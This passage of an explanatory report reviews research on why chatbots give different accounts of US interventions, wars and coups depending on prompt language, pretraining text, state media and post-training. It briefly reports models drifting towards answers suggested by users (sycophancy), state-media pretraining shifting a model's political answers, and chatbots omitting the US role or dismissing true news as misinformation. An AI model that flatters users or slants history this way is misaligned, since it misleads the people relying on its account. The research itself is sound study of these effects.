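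A chatbot uses the same parameters for every language, and it doesn't translate a Spanish question into English before answering. A Spanish question about Chile in 1973 resembles Chilean newspapers, memoirs and school websites, while an English one resembles US Senate reports and American textbooks, so the answers are likely to contain different details and phrases. Much, but not all, of what a model learns in one language is available in another. Post-training also plays a part. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) found that country bias arises at that stage and that the language of the prompt amplifies it.

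### What a sound comparison needs

The two questions have to mean the same thing, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. For Pelevina and Mervaala (2026), in *Whose story wins?*, the trouble came from a single word. They asked three chatbots about disputed Nordic history and politics in Finnish, Swedish and English, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek took the Finnish term for climate obstructionism to mean obstructing climate change itself, which is nearly the opposite. Adding the English term in brackets solved the problem. If they had missed it, the Finnish answers could have passed for a different political outlook. (Their study was exploratory, with prompts that changed as they went along, and it found only occasional differences between languages.)

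Words for coups are especially risky to translate. Pinochet's supporters called the Chilean coup a *pronunciamiento*, and Brazil's generals called theirs a *revolução*. A translator who uses either word takes a side, so people fluent in both languages should check every question.

Researchers also need repeated runs and several wordings of each question. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used 11 paraphrases of every statement in each of 14 languages. Such a design lets researchers check whether switching from English to Spanish changes the answers more than rewording the English does. The prompt format should stay the same throughout. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested open-weight models on Russian disinformation and found that prompt format was one of the things that mattered more than a model's nominal cultural origin.

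A weaker command of a language can look like a change of viewpoint. Suppose a model's answer on Guatemala mentions the CIA in English but not in K'iche', a Mayan language. The K'iche' answer might follow a different account of the 1954 coup, or the model might write short, vague answers about everything in K'iche'. Researchers can check by asking control questions about, say, an earthquake or a football final. If those K'iche' answers are just as short and vague, the problem is command of the language. Researchers can also ask directly, in K'iche', whether the CIA took part. If the model says yes, it has the information but left it out of its first answer.

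Inventing the event also avoids the problem, because no language then has more text about it. In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) had six models act out a fictional maritime crisis in ten games in English and ten in Turkish. Llama 4 made more threats in Turkish, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer. This suggests that language can change a model's tone even when there are no facts to recall, and that the direction of the change varies. But Llama always played the stand-in for Greece and Gemini the stand-in for the United States, so the difference may come from the roles rather than the models.

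Finally, the scorer may find one language harsher than another. To address this, *Cross-National Audit*, which compares English with local languages for 37 countries, translates the answers so that the judging model can compare each pair in both languages.

### Ukraine in 112 languages

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) is by far the largest study of a single conflict. In September 2026 Chupilkin asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine. The statements form ten matched pairs, each with a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian version. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement places substantial responsibility for the war on NATO's expansion, and the pro-Ukrainian statement places it on Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model scored every statement ten times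 in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 scores.

Chupilkin's balance score is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. If average agreement in some language were 20 out of 100 for the pro-Russian statements and 75 for the pro-Ukrainian ones, the balance would be −55. Zero would mean equal agreement with both sides, and −100 would mean complete agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements and none with the pro-Russian ones.

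| Language of the question | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, including Russian, though how strongly they did so varied by language. Most of the 25.52-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian comes from the Ukrainian answers, which are unusual by world standards, while the Russian answers are fairly ordinary. Chupilkin gave each country the average score of its official languages, and the mean over 197 countries and territories was −47.92. The Russian score is only three points from that mean, and the Ukrainian score is more than 22 points away.

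The scores also follow political divisions between countries. They were more favourable to Russia in countries where more people view Russia favourably (a correlation of 0.569 across 35 countries) and in countries that gave less support to Ukraine in UN votes (0.384 across 183). Among 41 donor countries, those with more pro-Ukrainian scores had given more aid relative to their economies (a correlation of −0.707). The aid correlation is strong for this kind of research, but the UN correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained. All three models showed the same pattern, and dropping any one pair of statements barely changed it.

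Weak command of the smaller languages could produce part of this. A model with a poor grasp of the twenty statements might give them all middling scores. Its balance would then be close to zero, which would look like sympathy for Russia next to the other languages. The Central African Republic has the most Russia-leaning score of any country, at −38.25, and Chupilkin notes that Russian military personnel have supported its army. But the country's official languages are French and Sango. If its score is the average of those two, French must be at about −49, slightly more pro-Ukrainian than the world mean. Sango alone would then account for the country's place at the top of the list, and models have very little Sango text to learn from. Mali, the Maldives and Laos also have some of the most Russia-leaning scores, and there is little text online in their official languages.

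This objection doesn't explain everything. Models handle Russian, Swedish and Mandarin well, yet scores in those languages differ by up to 11 points. If command of the language alone explained the differences, Ukrainian would be closer to zero than Russian, because there is much less text in it, but it is much further away. The comparison among aid donors is also fairly safe from this objection, because most donors are rich countries with well-covered languages. The translations are a weaker point, because Chupilkin had them generated and checked automatically and says that this does not establish that they mean the same thing. Testing undisputed statements in every language would have shown how much of the spread comes from poor understanding.

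Chupilkin tested English, Spanish and Portuguese but does not report scores separately for each language. Even separate scores would be weak evidence about default accounts, because the models were rating ready-made claims.

### Counting the dead

A viewpoint can also affect numerical estimates. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2024) repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, which they took from a database of conflict events. They asked about Israeli strikes on Gaza in Hebrew and Arabic, and about Turkish strikes on alleged members of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, in Turkish and Kurdish. The estimates were 34% lower (±11 percentage points) in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked.

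Answers in the attacker's language were also more likely to deny that the strike had happened, or to describe an attack by the other side instead. A simplified test of GPT-4 showed the same trends.

This design avoids some of the problems with opinion scores, because a death toll depends much less on nuances of translation than a statement about who was justified. The choice of conflicts also helps rule out language size as the explanation. The gap appeared both where the attacker's language has more speakers (Turkish has several times as many as Kurdish) and where it has fewer (Hebrew has far fewer than Arabic).

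When Steinert and Kazenwadel compared the model's figures with Arabic news reports from the days after each strike, however, the figures in both Hebrew and Arabic were too high, so the gap between them doesn't show that the Arabic answers were right and the Hebrew ones whitewashed. GPT-3.5 apparently couldn't match a strike to its death toll and gave figures from more famous attacks or running totals instead. These figures were larger in the victims' language because deadly attacks get more coverage there. Much of the apparent political slant therefore came from recall errors that happened to fall along political lines. Steinert warned in a University of Zurich statement that users would find it hard to notice either a slant or a recall error, because someone who asks in Hebrew never sees the Arabic answer.

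Steinert and Kazenwadel left out wars involving English-speaking countries, and therefore every American war, because AI works much better in English. But their method would suit the US invasion of Panama in 1989, for which estimates of Panamanian deaths range from a few hundred to several thousand. Current models handle Spanish much better than GPT-3.5 handled Kurdish, so the performance gap between languages is now a weaker reason to exclude such a case.

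### American power in Chinese and English

Two studies look at how models describe the United States itself in different languages, and both use Chinese. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, put 1,200 general questions to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and to OpenAI's o3-mini-high. They asked in English, in the simplified characters used in mainland China and in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. GPT-4o labelled the answers and found anti-US sentiment in 5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers in simplified Chinese, 2.4% in traditional Chinese and 0.4% in English. It found none in o3-mini-high's answers.

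One question was about what might lead a country to use force to protect its allies, and named no country. In simplified Chinese, DeepSeek cited Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya as cases of American "imperial overstretch". In traditional Chinese, it listed American failures but also the Falklands War, Russia's war in Ukraine and the Saudi campaign in Yemen. In English, it briefly mentioned Vietnam and Iraq and otherwise discussed principles. According to Huang and colleagues' summaries, none of the three answers mentioned a US intervention in Latin America.

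On the 90 questions about geopolitics, DeepSeek gave 14 answers labelled anti-US in simplified Chinese, 4 in traditional Chinese and 3 in English. Simplified and traditional characters are two scripts for the same language, and DeepSeek is fluent in both, so weak command is unlikely to explain the difference between them. DeepSeek seems to be responding to which society usually uses each script. However, the numbers are small, and DeepSeek sometimes answered traditional questions in simplified characters, which makes the comparison less clear.

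The label should be read with caution because it measures tone and balance, not accuracy. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq were long and expensive, but an answer that says so with examples can score worse than one that gives no examples. The English answer counts as unbiased partly because it says little about what the United States did. Huang and colleagues also set the label's threshold at a score of 1 in their description but 2 in their instructions to GPT-4o. They translated the questions by machine, and one person checked a sample of the labels, agreeing with GPT-4o on 57 of 60 DeepSeek answers.

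*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) is a more careful comparison and the only one of these studies to include Latin America. Lim and Röttger took 30 issues concerning the United States from Chinese news and 30 concerning China from American news. They asked four models to write about these issues in English and Chinese, for example in an outline for a report or the plot of a novel. They translated the requests by hand and checked their judging model against 500 human-labelled answers. The table gives the percentage of answers favourable or unfavourable to the issue, for the 30 issues concerning the United States.

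| Model | Favourable: English | Favourable: Chinese | Unfavourable: English | Unfavourable: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1 | 27.1 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 20.9 | 24.3 | 17.8 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.7 | 16.6 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-3 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 19.0 | 30.4 |

Switching to Chinese made the two Chinese models much more critical, while the two American models became slightly more favourable. It would therefore be wrong to say that Chinese questions simply produce anti-American answers. (A favourable answer isn't always a pro-American one either, since the issues include closer ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States.)

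One of the 30 issues was "U.S. influence in Latin America". Lim and Röttger compared effects with a measure that is zero when two sets of answers have the same mix of stances and rises as the mixes diverge. On this issue, changing the language gave 0.021 and changing between American and Chinese models gave 0.096, more than four times as much. The Chinese models were more critical. Language had a much larger effect on issues in which China has a direct stake, with 0.091 on US policy towards Taiwan and 0.127 on the South China Sea. On Greenland and Canada, its effect was about as small as on Latin America.

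The language of the question seems to matter most when the people who write in that language have their own dispute over the subject. China has no such dispute over Guatemala. This result doesn't show what would happen in Spanish, and it concerns a broad topic from recent news, not a particular coup. A model could write a critical report on US influence without mentioning the 1954 coup.

### What carries over to Spanish and Portuguese

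Spanish speakers are on every side of the disputes about US interventions. In the cases where language made the clearest difference, it belonged mainly to one party, as Ukrainian does to Ukraine, Hebrew to Israel, and simplified Chinese to mainland China. Spanish is the language of both Cuba's state newspapers and Cuban exiles in Miami, and more than 40 million people in the United States speak it at home. Washington's own propaganda was also often in Spanish. The CIA's radio station broadcast to Guatemalans in Spanish in 1954, and the agency paid the Spanish-language newspaper *El Mercurio*. A model that learns from Spanish text therefore learns Washington's version along with the replies to it.

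English text is just as mixed, so there is no good reason to expect models to give the American government's account in English and the victims' account in Spanish. The plain answers about the Chilean coup that left out the United States were in Spanish, so asking in the region's main language doesn't guarantee that the answer will mention the American role.

Chupilkin's country scores show how poorly a single Spanish score would represent Latin American opinion. Every country whose only official language is Spanish gets the same score, yet Chile voted for all six of the UN resolutions in the comparison and Cuba voted for none. The same problem affects the finding in *Cross-National Audit* that answers are more favourable in the local language where the press is less free. Cuba's press is among the least free in the world, but Cubans abroad and journalists in freer countries also write about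 Cuba in Spanish.

The one direct comparison of Spanish and English across several models tests political ideology rather than accounts of history. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (*Same Model, Different Politics?*, 2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale. On the economic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about one point further right in Spanish than in English, GPT-4o scored slightly further left, and Mistral hardly changed. On the social scale, GPT-5.2 was a little more libertarian in Spanish and Qwen a little more authoritarian. All five models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

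GPT-4o used more far-right rhetoric in Spanish about memorials to dictatorships, including the Allende monument. If the model simply leaned further right in Spanish, its questionnaire answers should have shifted that way too, but they shifted slightly to the left. However, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the questionnaire's official translations and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the translation from that of the model.

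The pattern may be different in Portuguese. Most Portuguese speakers are Brazilian, so it is closer to being one country's language, and the answer to a Portuguese question about the 1964 coup would draw on Brazil's own argument over whether the army saved the country or destroyed its democracy. That argument is mainly about Brazilians, so the answer could easily give less attention to the American warships. Portuguese speakers have less at stake in Guatemala or Chile, and the Chinese results suggest that the language would have a smaller effect there, though nobody has tested either guess.

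For some of the people most affected, the main problem is still that models handle their language poorly. Most of the identified victims of Guatemala's civil war were Maya, but Chupilkin's 112 languages include no Mayan language, though they do include Aymara and Guaraní. If a chatbot answering in K'iche' gives a poor account of the 1954 coup, the most likely reason is that it was trained on very little K'iche' text.

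### The missing experiment

A direct test would not be expensive. Historians could choose six events: the coups in Guatemala, Chile and Brazil, the contra war, and two comparison cases. One comparison could be a Soviet intervention, such as Czechoslovakia in 1968, to show whether answers change with the language only for U.S. interventions. The other could be a disaster with no foreign role, such as the Peruvian earthquake of 1970, to measure how full and accurate a model's answers are in each language on a nonpolitical subject.

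Each question should be as plain as "What happened in Chile in 1973?" and have five wordings in each of English, Spanish and Portuguese. Native speakers should write and check the wordings, avoiding loaded terms for the coup. Running each wording twenty times on three current models would produce 5,400 answers, less than a tenth of Chupilkin's total. Researchers should use fresh accounts with memory and web search switched off.

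Scorers would then check each answer against the points that historians regard as settled. They would record whether it mentions the United States without a prompt, whether it names the Guatemalan officers or the Chilean generals, and whether it presents the US government's fears as facts. The scorers should work from translations, without knowing each answer's original language. After each answer, the model would be asked directly about the missing facts in a separate conversation in the same language, to distinguish what it doesn't know from what it leaves out.

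It would also help to ask some questions in English with a request to reply in Spanish, and the reverse. If the account changes with the language of the reply, the model may be reproducing how writers in that language usually describe the event. If it changes with the language of the question, the model may be adapting to who is likely asking. In Spanish, the wording could even indicate the user's country, since Cubans, Chileans and Argentines word the same question differently. DeepSeek's answers changed with the script of the question, so a few regional phrases might be enough to change an answer about the Bay of Pigs.

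## Where does a model's default account come from?

A model that describes the Chilean coup without mentioning the United States may be repeating the usual version in its training text, or it may be following habits that its developer added in post-training. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the answer, because a developer can redo post-training in weeks but can't rewrite seventy years of newspapers. (When a system searches the web, the pages it finds also shape the answer, mostly on recent events.)

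### How Washington sets the range of debate in the news

English dominates most pretraining text. Meta reported in 2023 that English made up about 90% of the pretraining text for its Llama 2 models. Much of what English speakers have written about US interventions is based on the work of American reporters, who relied heavily on officials in Washington.

The political scientist W. Lance Bennett described the effect of that reliance in "Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States" (1990). His indexing hypothesis holds that journalists match the range of opinion in their coverage to the range among officials. Critics of a policy get plenty of space when Congress and the president are fighting over it but mostly disappear when the two agree, whatever the public thinks. Bennett tested this on *New York Times* coverage of funding for the contras between 1983 and 1986, using the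 newspaper's published index. US officials supplied most of the opinions in the news stories. Criticism on the opinion pages was common while Congress resisted the Reagan administration's requests for money and faded when that resistance collapsed in 1986, although polls still showed that most Americans opposed the aid.

Later researchers have mostly supported Bennett, with some corrections. Scott Althaus and colleagues studied the *Times*'s coverage of the US conflict with Libya in 1985 and 1986, and found that reporters turned to foreign critics when Congress was quiet, so the coverage included a wider range of opinion than there was in Washington. Althaus and two of those colleagues also showed that a newspaper's index can be a poor guide to whose opinions the full articles contain, which is a problem for Bennett's method.

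In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky argued that ownership, advertising, dependence on official sources, organised complaints and anti-communism lead the American press to serve government and business without any censorship. One of their main examples is close to a natural country swap, because it compares coverage of two elections held in 1984. El Salvador voted in March, under a government Washington supported, and Nicaragua voted in November, under a government Washington was trying to overthrow. According to Herman and Chomsky, the *New York Times* focused on turnout and rebel threats in El Salvador and hardly asked whether newspapers, unions and left-wing parties could operate there. It did ask those questions about Nicaragua, and took much less interest in turnout.

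Herman and Chomsky chose which two elections to compare, and no two real elections differ only in which country held them. Nicaragua's best-known opposition candidate, Arturo Cruz, refused to run, while El Salvador's left stayed out after death squads had murdered many of its leaders. That difference is a weak defense of the *Times*, because it was a reason to scrutinize El Salvador's election more closely. Walter LaFeber, a New Left historian of Central America, raised a better objection in his review of the book. He asked how critics of Reagan's policy, including himself, could cite press stories against that policy if the press was so bad.

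LaFeber's objection applies to language models too. Slanted coverage can still contain the facts a critic needs, and a model learns from those facts as well as from the slant.

Perry's list from ChatGPT suggests that models don't simply inherit the news of the day, which tends to reflect the range of debate among officials (a pattern called indexing). If they did, they should be frank about the contras, over whom Congress fought for years, and mild about Guatemala in 1954, where both parties backed the administration. Instead, ChatGPT blamed the CIA outright for Guatemala but repeated the official reason for the Dominican intervention of 1965, which Senator William Fulbright had denounced at the time. One list is weak evidence, but a likely explanation is that ChatGPT had also learned from what historians and reporters wrote decades later. Indexing should matter more for interventions that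 historians and reporters have not re-examined.

### What the training text contains

Nobody seems to have counted how often training text mentions the CIA alongside the Chilean coup. The closest work, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), concerns domestic politics. It sampled the English training data of three open models. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents took a political side, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, from about 1.7 to 1 in one pretraining collection to 6.3 to 1 in a post-training one. On eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the models' positions correlated strongly with those in their data (0.88 on average). Most of the base models, which had been pretrained but not post-trained, already showed the pattern.

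This finding gives some support to critics of "woke" AI, although none of the eight issues concerns coups. It is weaker evidence about which stage of training is responsible, because the post-training documents lean in the same directions as the pretraining ones, but more strongly, and a model that agrees with both could have learned from either. Ceron and colleagues also stress that their correlations don't prove that changing the data would change the model.

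Developers nearly always include Wikipedia in training data. *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) compares how 20 language editions describe the parties in 158 wars since 1900, measuring how much power and agency the wording gives each party and how favourable it is. Editions differed systematically on wars that involved their own language community, though only some favoured their own side. They described other wars in much the same way. By that pattern, the English and Spanish articles on Guatemala might well differ, while a Portuguese one would resemble those in other languages whose speakers were not involved. However, most coups would not count as wars, and there seems to be no published comparison of the three editions on Guatemala, Chile or Brazil.

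The nearest example from the region is the Falklands war of 1982. CIOL, the British institute for linguists, notes that the English article refers to an "Argentine invasion" and the Spanish one to a "British occupation". The phrases may describe different events, since Argentines date the occupation from 1833. If so, the editions disagree about when the conflict began, which is harder for a reader to notice than a disagreement about who was right.

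A model can pick up a viewpoint from an article's format as well as from its sentences. LLMpedia's article *Chilean military coup of 1973*, which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote from memory for a research project, has a summary box like Wikipedia's. The box lists the coup under "Cold War" and names two combatants, Allende's supporters and insurgents from the Chilean army and navy. This kind of box has fields for the larger conflict and the two sides, but no obvious place for a foreign government that paid for opposition newspapers and cut off credit.

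### State media in the pretraining data

The clearest demonstration that pretraining text can change a political answer comes from China. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues first searched CulturaX, a large public collection of web text used for training, for documents that shared runs of five words with articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24% in some cases.

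Companies might have filtered state media out of their training data, so researchers gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed 3 to 10% of them, a rate at least as high as for phrases from ordinary web pages. This suggests that the models had seen the state-media phrases in training, probably many times.

In an experiment, the researchers then continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, an open-weight model from Meta, on one of three sets of text: scripted state media, other state-controlled media, or general web text from CulturaX. They asked the retrained and original models questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, and compared the answers. The model retrained on 6,400 scripted documents gave the more pro-government answer in about 80% of comparisons. In one example, the original model called China "an autocratic country",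 and the retrained one called it a democracy.

*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page on the project's website, adds that all three sets of text made the answers more favourable and that scripted media had the strongest effect. So part of the change came from training on more Chinese text of any kind, some of which was recycled state media. The slant also spread to other languages, most of all to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

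The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in ordinary training. By Meta's figures, only 0.13% of Llama 2's original text was Chinese, so a few thousand documents could easily dominate. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article in Good Authority, cautions that recently added documents have more influence than earlier ones. The researchers' audits of commercial models by language, including the 37-country comparison, fit the same explanation but can't prove it.

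American official accounts could reach models in the same way. Washington doesn't run the domestic press as Beijing does, but the process Waight and colleagues describe depends less on ownership than on repetition. Brandon Stewart, a member of the team, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like part of the background. Reporters who index their coverage to official debate would also spread official phrases, without being ordered to. The CIA also paid directly for coverage in *El Mercurio*, and a model trained on those articles has no way to detect who paid for them.

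US government publications are convenient training material because they have no domestic copyright. They include both the Church Committee's reports and Dulles's speeches, and it is unknown whether their net effect favours Washington's account. Researchers could search CulturaX, a multilingual training dataset, for five-word matches with State Department briefings, the committee's reports and Cuba's state newspapers to find out how much of each it contains.

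### The argument for post-training

Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates after pretraining. They compared the base and chat versions of seven small open-weight models, three Western (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) and four Chinese. Each model read short scenarios about a dispute between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from the first country enters the second country's airspace, and the second shoots it down. The researchers filled in the names from eight countries, including the United States, China and Venezuela, which gives 28 pairs. They asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably.

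They measured the probability that each model assigned to "A" and to "B" as the next word, rather than collecting written answers, and averaged over both orders of the countries' names. Picking the same country as both more and less justified does not show a consistent preference, so they based their main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios where the preferred letter usually switched when the question was reversed.

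The scores are log-odds, so zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The Chinese models scored as follows in English.

| Model | Base version | Chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

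The three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. In total, six of the seven models moved towards their makers' side, but a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. GLM's result is doubtful because its base version behaved unlike the other six base models, and Zhipu may have included some chat training in it.

The chat versions of Llama and Gemma disfavoured China least when its opponent was the United States, and most when it was a country such as Indonesia, Canada or Australia. The evidence therefore doesn't show that post-training makes American models pro-American.

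The claim that the language of the prompt amplifies the bias is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rests mainly on Mistral, a French model that favoured France when the scenarios were in French and disfavoured it when they were in English. But in English, Mistral's chat version put only 9% of its probability on the two letters combined, so the comparison depends on that small share. Across all seven model families, switching to Chinese did not shift the chat versions detectably more than the base versions.

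### What a base model's choice can show

Near-equal odds from a base model could mean several things, and may not reflect a judgement of anyone's conduct. Almost all the base models put at least 99% of their probability on "A" or "B", so they had recognised the multiple-choice format, but even a small model can predict that a letter comes next without making such a judgement. Mistral's base model put only 0.04% on those letters, which makes its score meaningless.

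The base model, which can continue an embassy cable as readily as a union pamphlet, may instead contain both sides' versions, with the scenario favouring neither. The two would then average near zero even though the model isn't neutral, and post-training would make one of the existing versions more prominent. Bladon and Bent accept that they can't rule this out. They write that base models "may carry latent biases" that the test doesn't bring out, though they think Qwen's large shift makes this less likely for Qwen.

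Research on a different kind of bias shows that pretraining and post-training can both contribute. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined seven ways in which a cue in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by the user, can pull a model towards a particular answer. Base models almost never followed the cues, but their internal activity contained a weak trace of the bias, which post-training made three to five times stronger. A model's behaviour therefore doesn't show everything it learned in pretraining. For most of the biases, though, the trace in the base models was barely detectable, so much of the effect came from post-training.

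It is also unclear how well a model's choice of letter predicts the several paragraphs a user would read in a default account of a coup. When Bladon and Bent had the chat models explain themselves in a sentence or two before choosing, the score of Qwen, the strongest example of a pro-China model, fell from 2.91 to 0.84. Its choices then barely favoured China on average, although six of the seven models kept the same overall direction.

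### Do the two results conflict?

Waight and colleagues changed a model's pretraining and saw its answers change, while Bladon and Bent saw a preference appear only after post-training. The two teams measured different things. Bladon and Bent asked about an invented aircraft incident that no training document describes, so a model had only the countries' names to go on. In their Chinese study, Waight and colleagues asked about real leaders and institutions, which thousands of documents describe. A question about Guatemala in 1954 is much more like the questions in the Chinese study.

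Comparing a model's base and chat versions also doesn't cleanly separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Alibaba used earlier chat models to filter Qwen 2.5's pretraining text and to write some of it, as *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* points out. If an earlier chat model favored one account of a coup, the next base model could learn to favor it from that text.

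Two further studies give pretraining the larger role, though neither concerns history. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases. The researchers trained two base models on each other's instruction data and found that the resulting biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. The same was true of modified versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

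Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, used Olmo 3, whose developer has published every stage of its training. They asked the model to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, 30 times each. After the first round of post-training, it always named the monarch. They then put the same choice into everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a preference deep if it persisted in these situations and shallow if it did not.

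| Stage of Olmo 3 | Deep preferences | Shallow preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After training on sample answers | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Post-training added many favourites that depended on the exact wording, but few that persisted when the setting changed. The most persistent favourites matched the base model's first choice 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the least persistent. These percentages are shares of 4,442 questions.

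If what holds for butterflies also holds for historical accounts, which is a large assumption, an account of the Chilean coup that a model gives however the user words the question probably comes from pretraining. An account that it gives for "What happened in Chile in 1973?" but not for "How did Allende's government end?" more likely comes from post-training.

### The "American exceptionalism" feature

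Researchers can also look for a pro-American tendency inside a model, which turns each word it processes into a long list of numbers. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that recurs with a particular topic or tendency. Steering means strengthening a feature by adding its pattern to the numbers while the model writes, or weakening it by subtracting the pattern.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the Chinese model Qwen3-8B. It used a crosscoder, a program that learns one common list of features for two models, and reserved a small part of the list for features found in only one of them. The part reserved for Llama included a feature that the paper labelled "American exceptionalism", and the part reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

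Turning Llama's feature up changed a balanced answer into a strong assertion of American superiority, and the model brought up American greatness in reply to prompts about other countries. Turning the feature down produced nothing interpretable. Adding the corresponding pattern to Qwen had almost no effect. Turning Qwen's own feature up produced propaganda about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and turning it down replaced the model's usual refusal with a more truthful answer.

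Removing Qwen's feature changes its answer, so its normal behaviour evidently depends on that feature. There is no such evidence that a patriotic American voice shapes what Llama writes about Guatemala by default. The experiment shows only that Llama can write in that voice when steered, which is unsurprising for a model trained on so much American text. The feature also appeared in only four of five training runs of the crosscoder, and the researchers were looking specifically for ideological features among many that made no meaningful difference to behaviour.

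Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the feature came from. Both models had already been through post-training, so it could have come from either pretraining or post-training. One test would be to add Llama's pattern for the feature to its base version and see whether the same voice appears. A more useful test would be to turn the feature up and down while asking a plain question about the Chilean coup, and check whether the United States appears in or disappears from the answer.

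### Do models reflect their makers?

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring default accounts than the forced-choice tests do. The researchers asked 19 models simply to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages. They then showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from very negative to very positive.

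The models' answers differed by the region where their makers are based. Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders than American models answering in English, which were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition and Chinese human rights activists. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty.

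The title overstates the evidence. Differences between models in the same language suggest that companies' decisions matter, but those decisions include which text to use in pretraining as well as how to tune the model afterwards. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify the causes.

The ratings in English, French and Spanish were strongly correlated, which is another reason not to expect answers in Spanish to give a Latin American viewpoint. But the ratings measure approval, and a model can disapprove of Pinochet without mentioning Nixon. Buyl and colleagues have published their data, and the list of figures almost certainly includes Allende, Pinochet and Kissinger, so a historian could check which descriptions mention US involvement.

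### Which cause fits past interventions best?

Pretraining text is the best-supported source of a model's default account of real events from decades ago. It supplies the names, the dates and the usual order of causes, and Waight and colleagues showed that changing it can reverse a model's answer about a government. The evidence for post-training is stronger on the narrower question of whether a model takes a side when given only the names of two countries. Neither conclusion comes from a test on a Latin American coup.

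Post-training probably matters more for how a model answers a plain question. The three chatbots in Rojas Sepúlveda's thesis could describe the US role in Chile when she asked about it, so they had learned the facts that they left out of their answers to plain questions. They may have left them out because most short Spanish summaries of the coup do, or because post-training had taught them to give short, uncontroversial answers and the foreign role was the first detail they omitted.

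Researchers could use Olmo 3 to separate these explanations, because its training data and intermediate versions are public. They could give each version the opening line of an encyclopedia article on the coup, then count how many continuations mention the United States and how many of the short summaries in the training data do. If the base version mentions the United States about as often as those summaries do and the chat version rarely does, post-training is causing the omission. If the summaries rarely mention it, the omission was there before post-training.

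## Whose reporting do models use when an intervention is recent?

Web search matters most when an intervention happens after a model's training data ends. The model's account then depends largely on which outlets it retrieves, and if it doesn't search, it answers from outdated information.

The US intervention in Venezuela is a recent example. Early on 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and sent them to the United States to face criminal charges (Fortune, 2026). Donald Trump said the same day that the United States would "run the country" until a transition (Jacobson and Ramirez Uribe, 2026, *Fact-checking Donald Trump following U.S. attacks on Venezuela*). No model in use at the time had learned about the raid in training.

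### Chatbots that denied the raid

Hours after the raid, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, answered that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and attributed contrary reports to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. *Wired* called this expected behaviour, because the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024.

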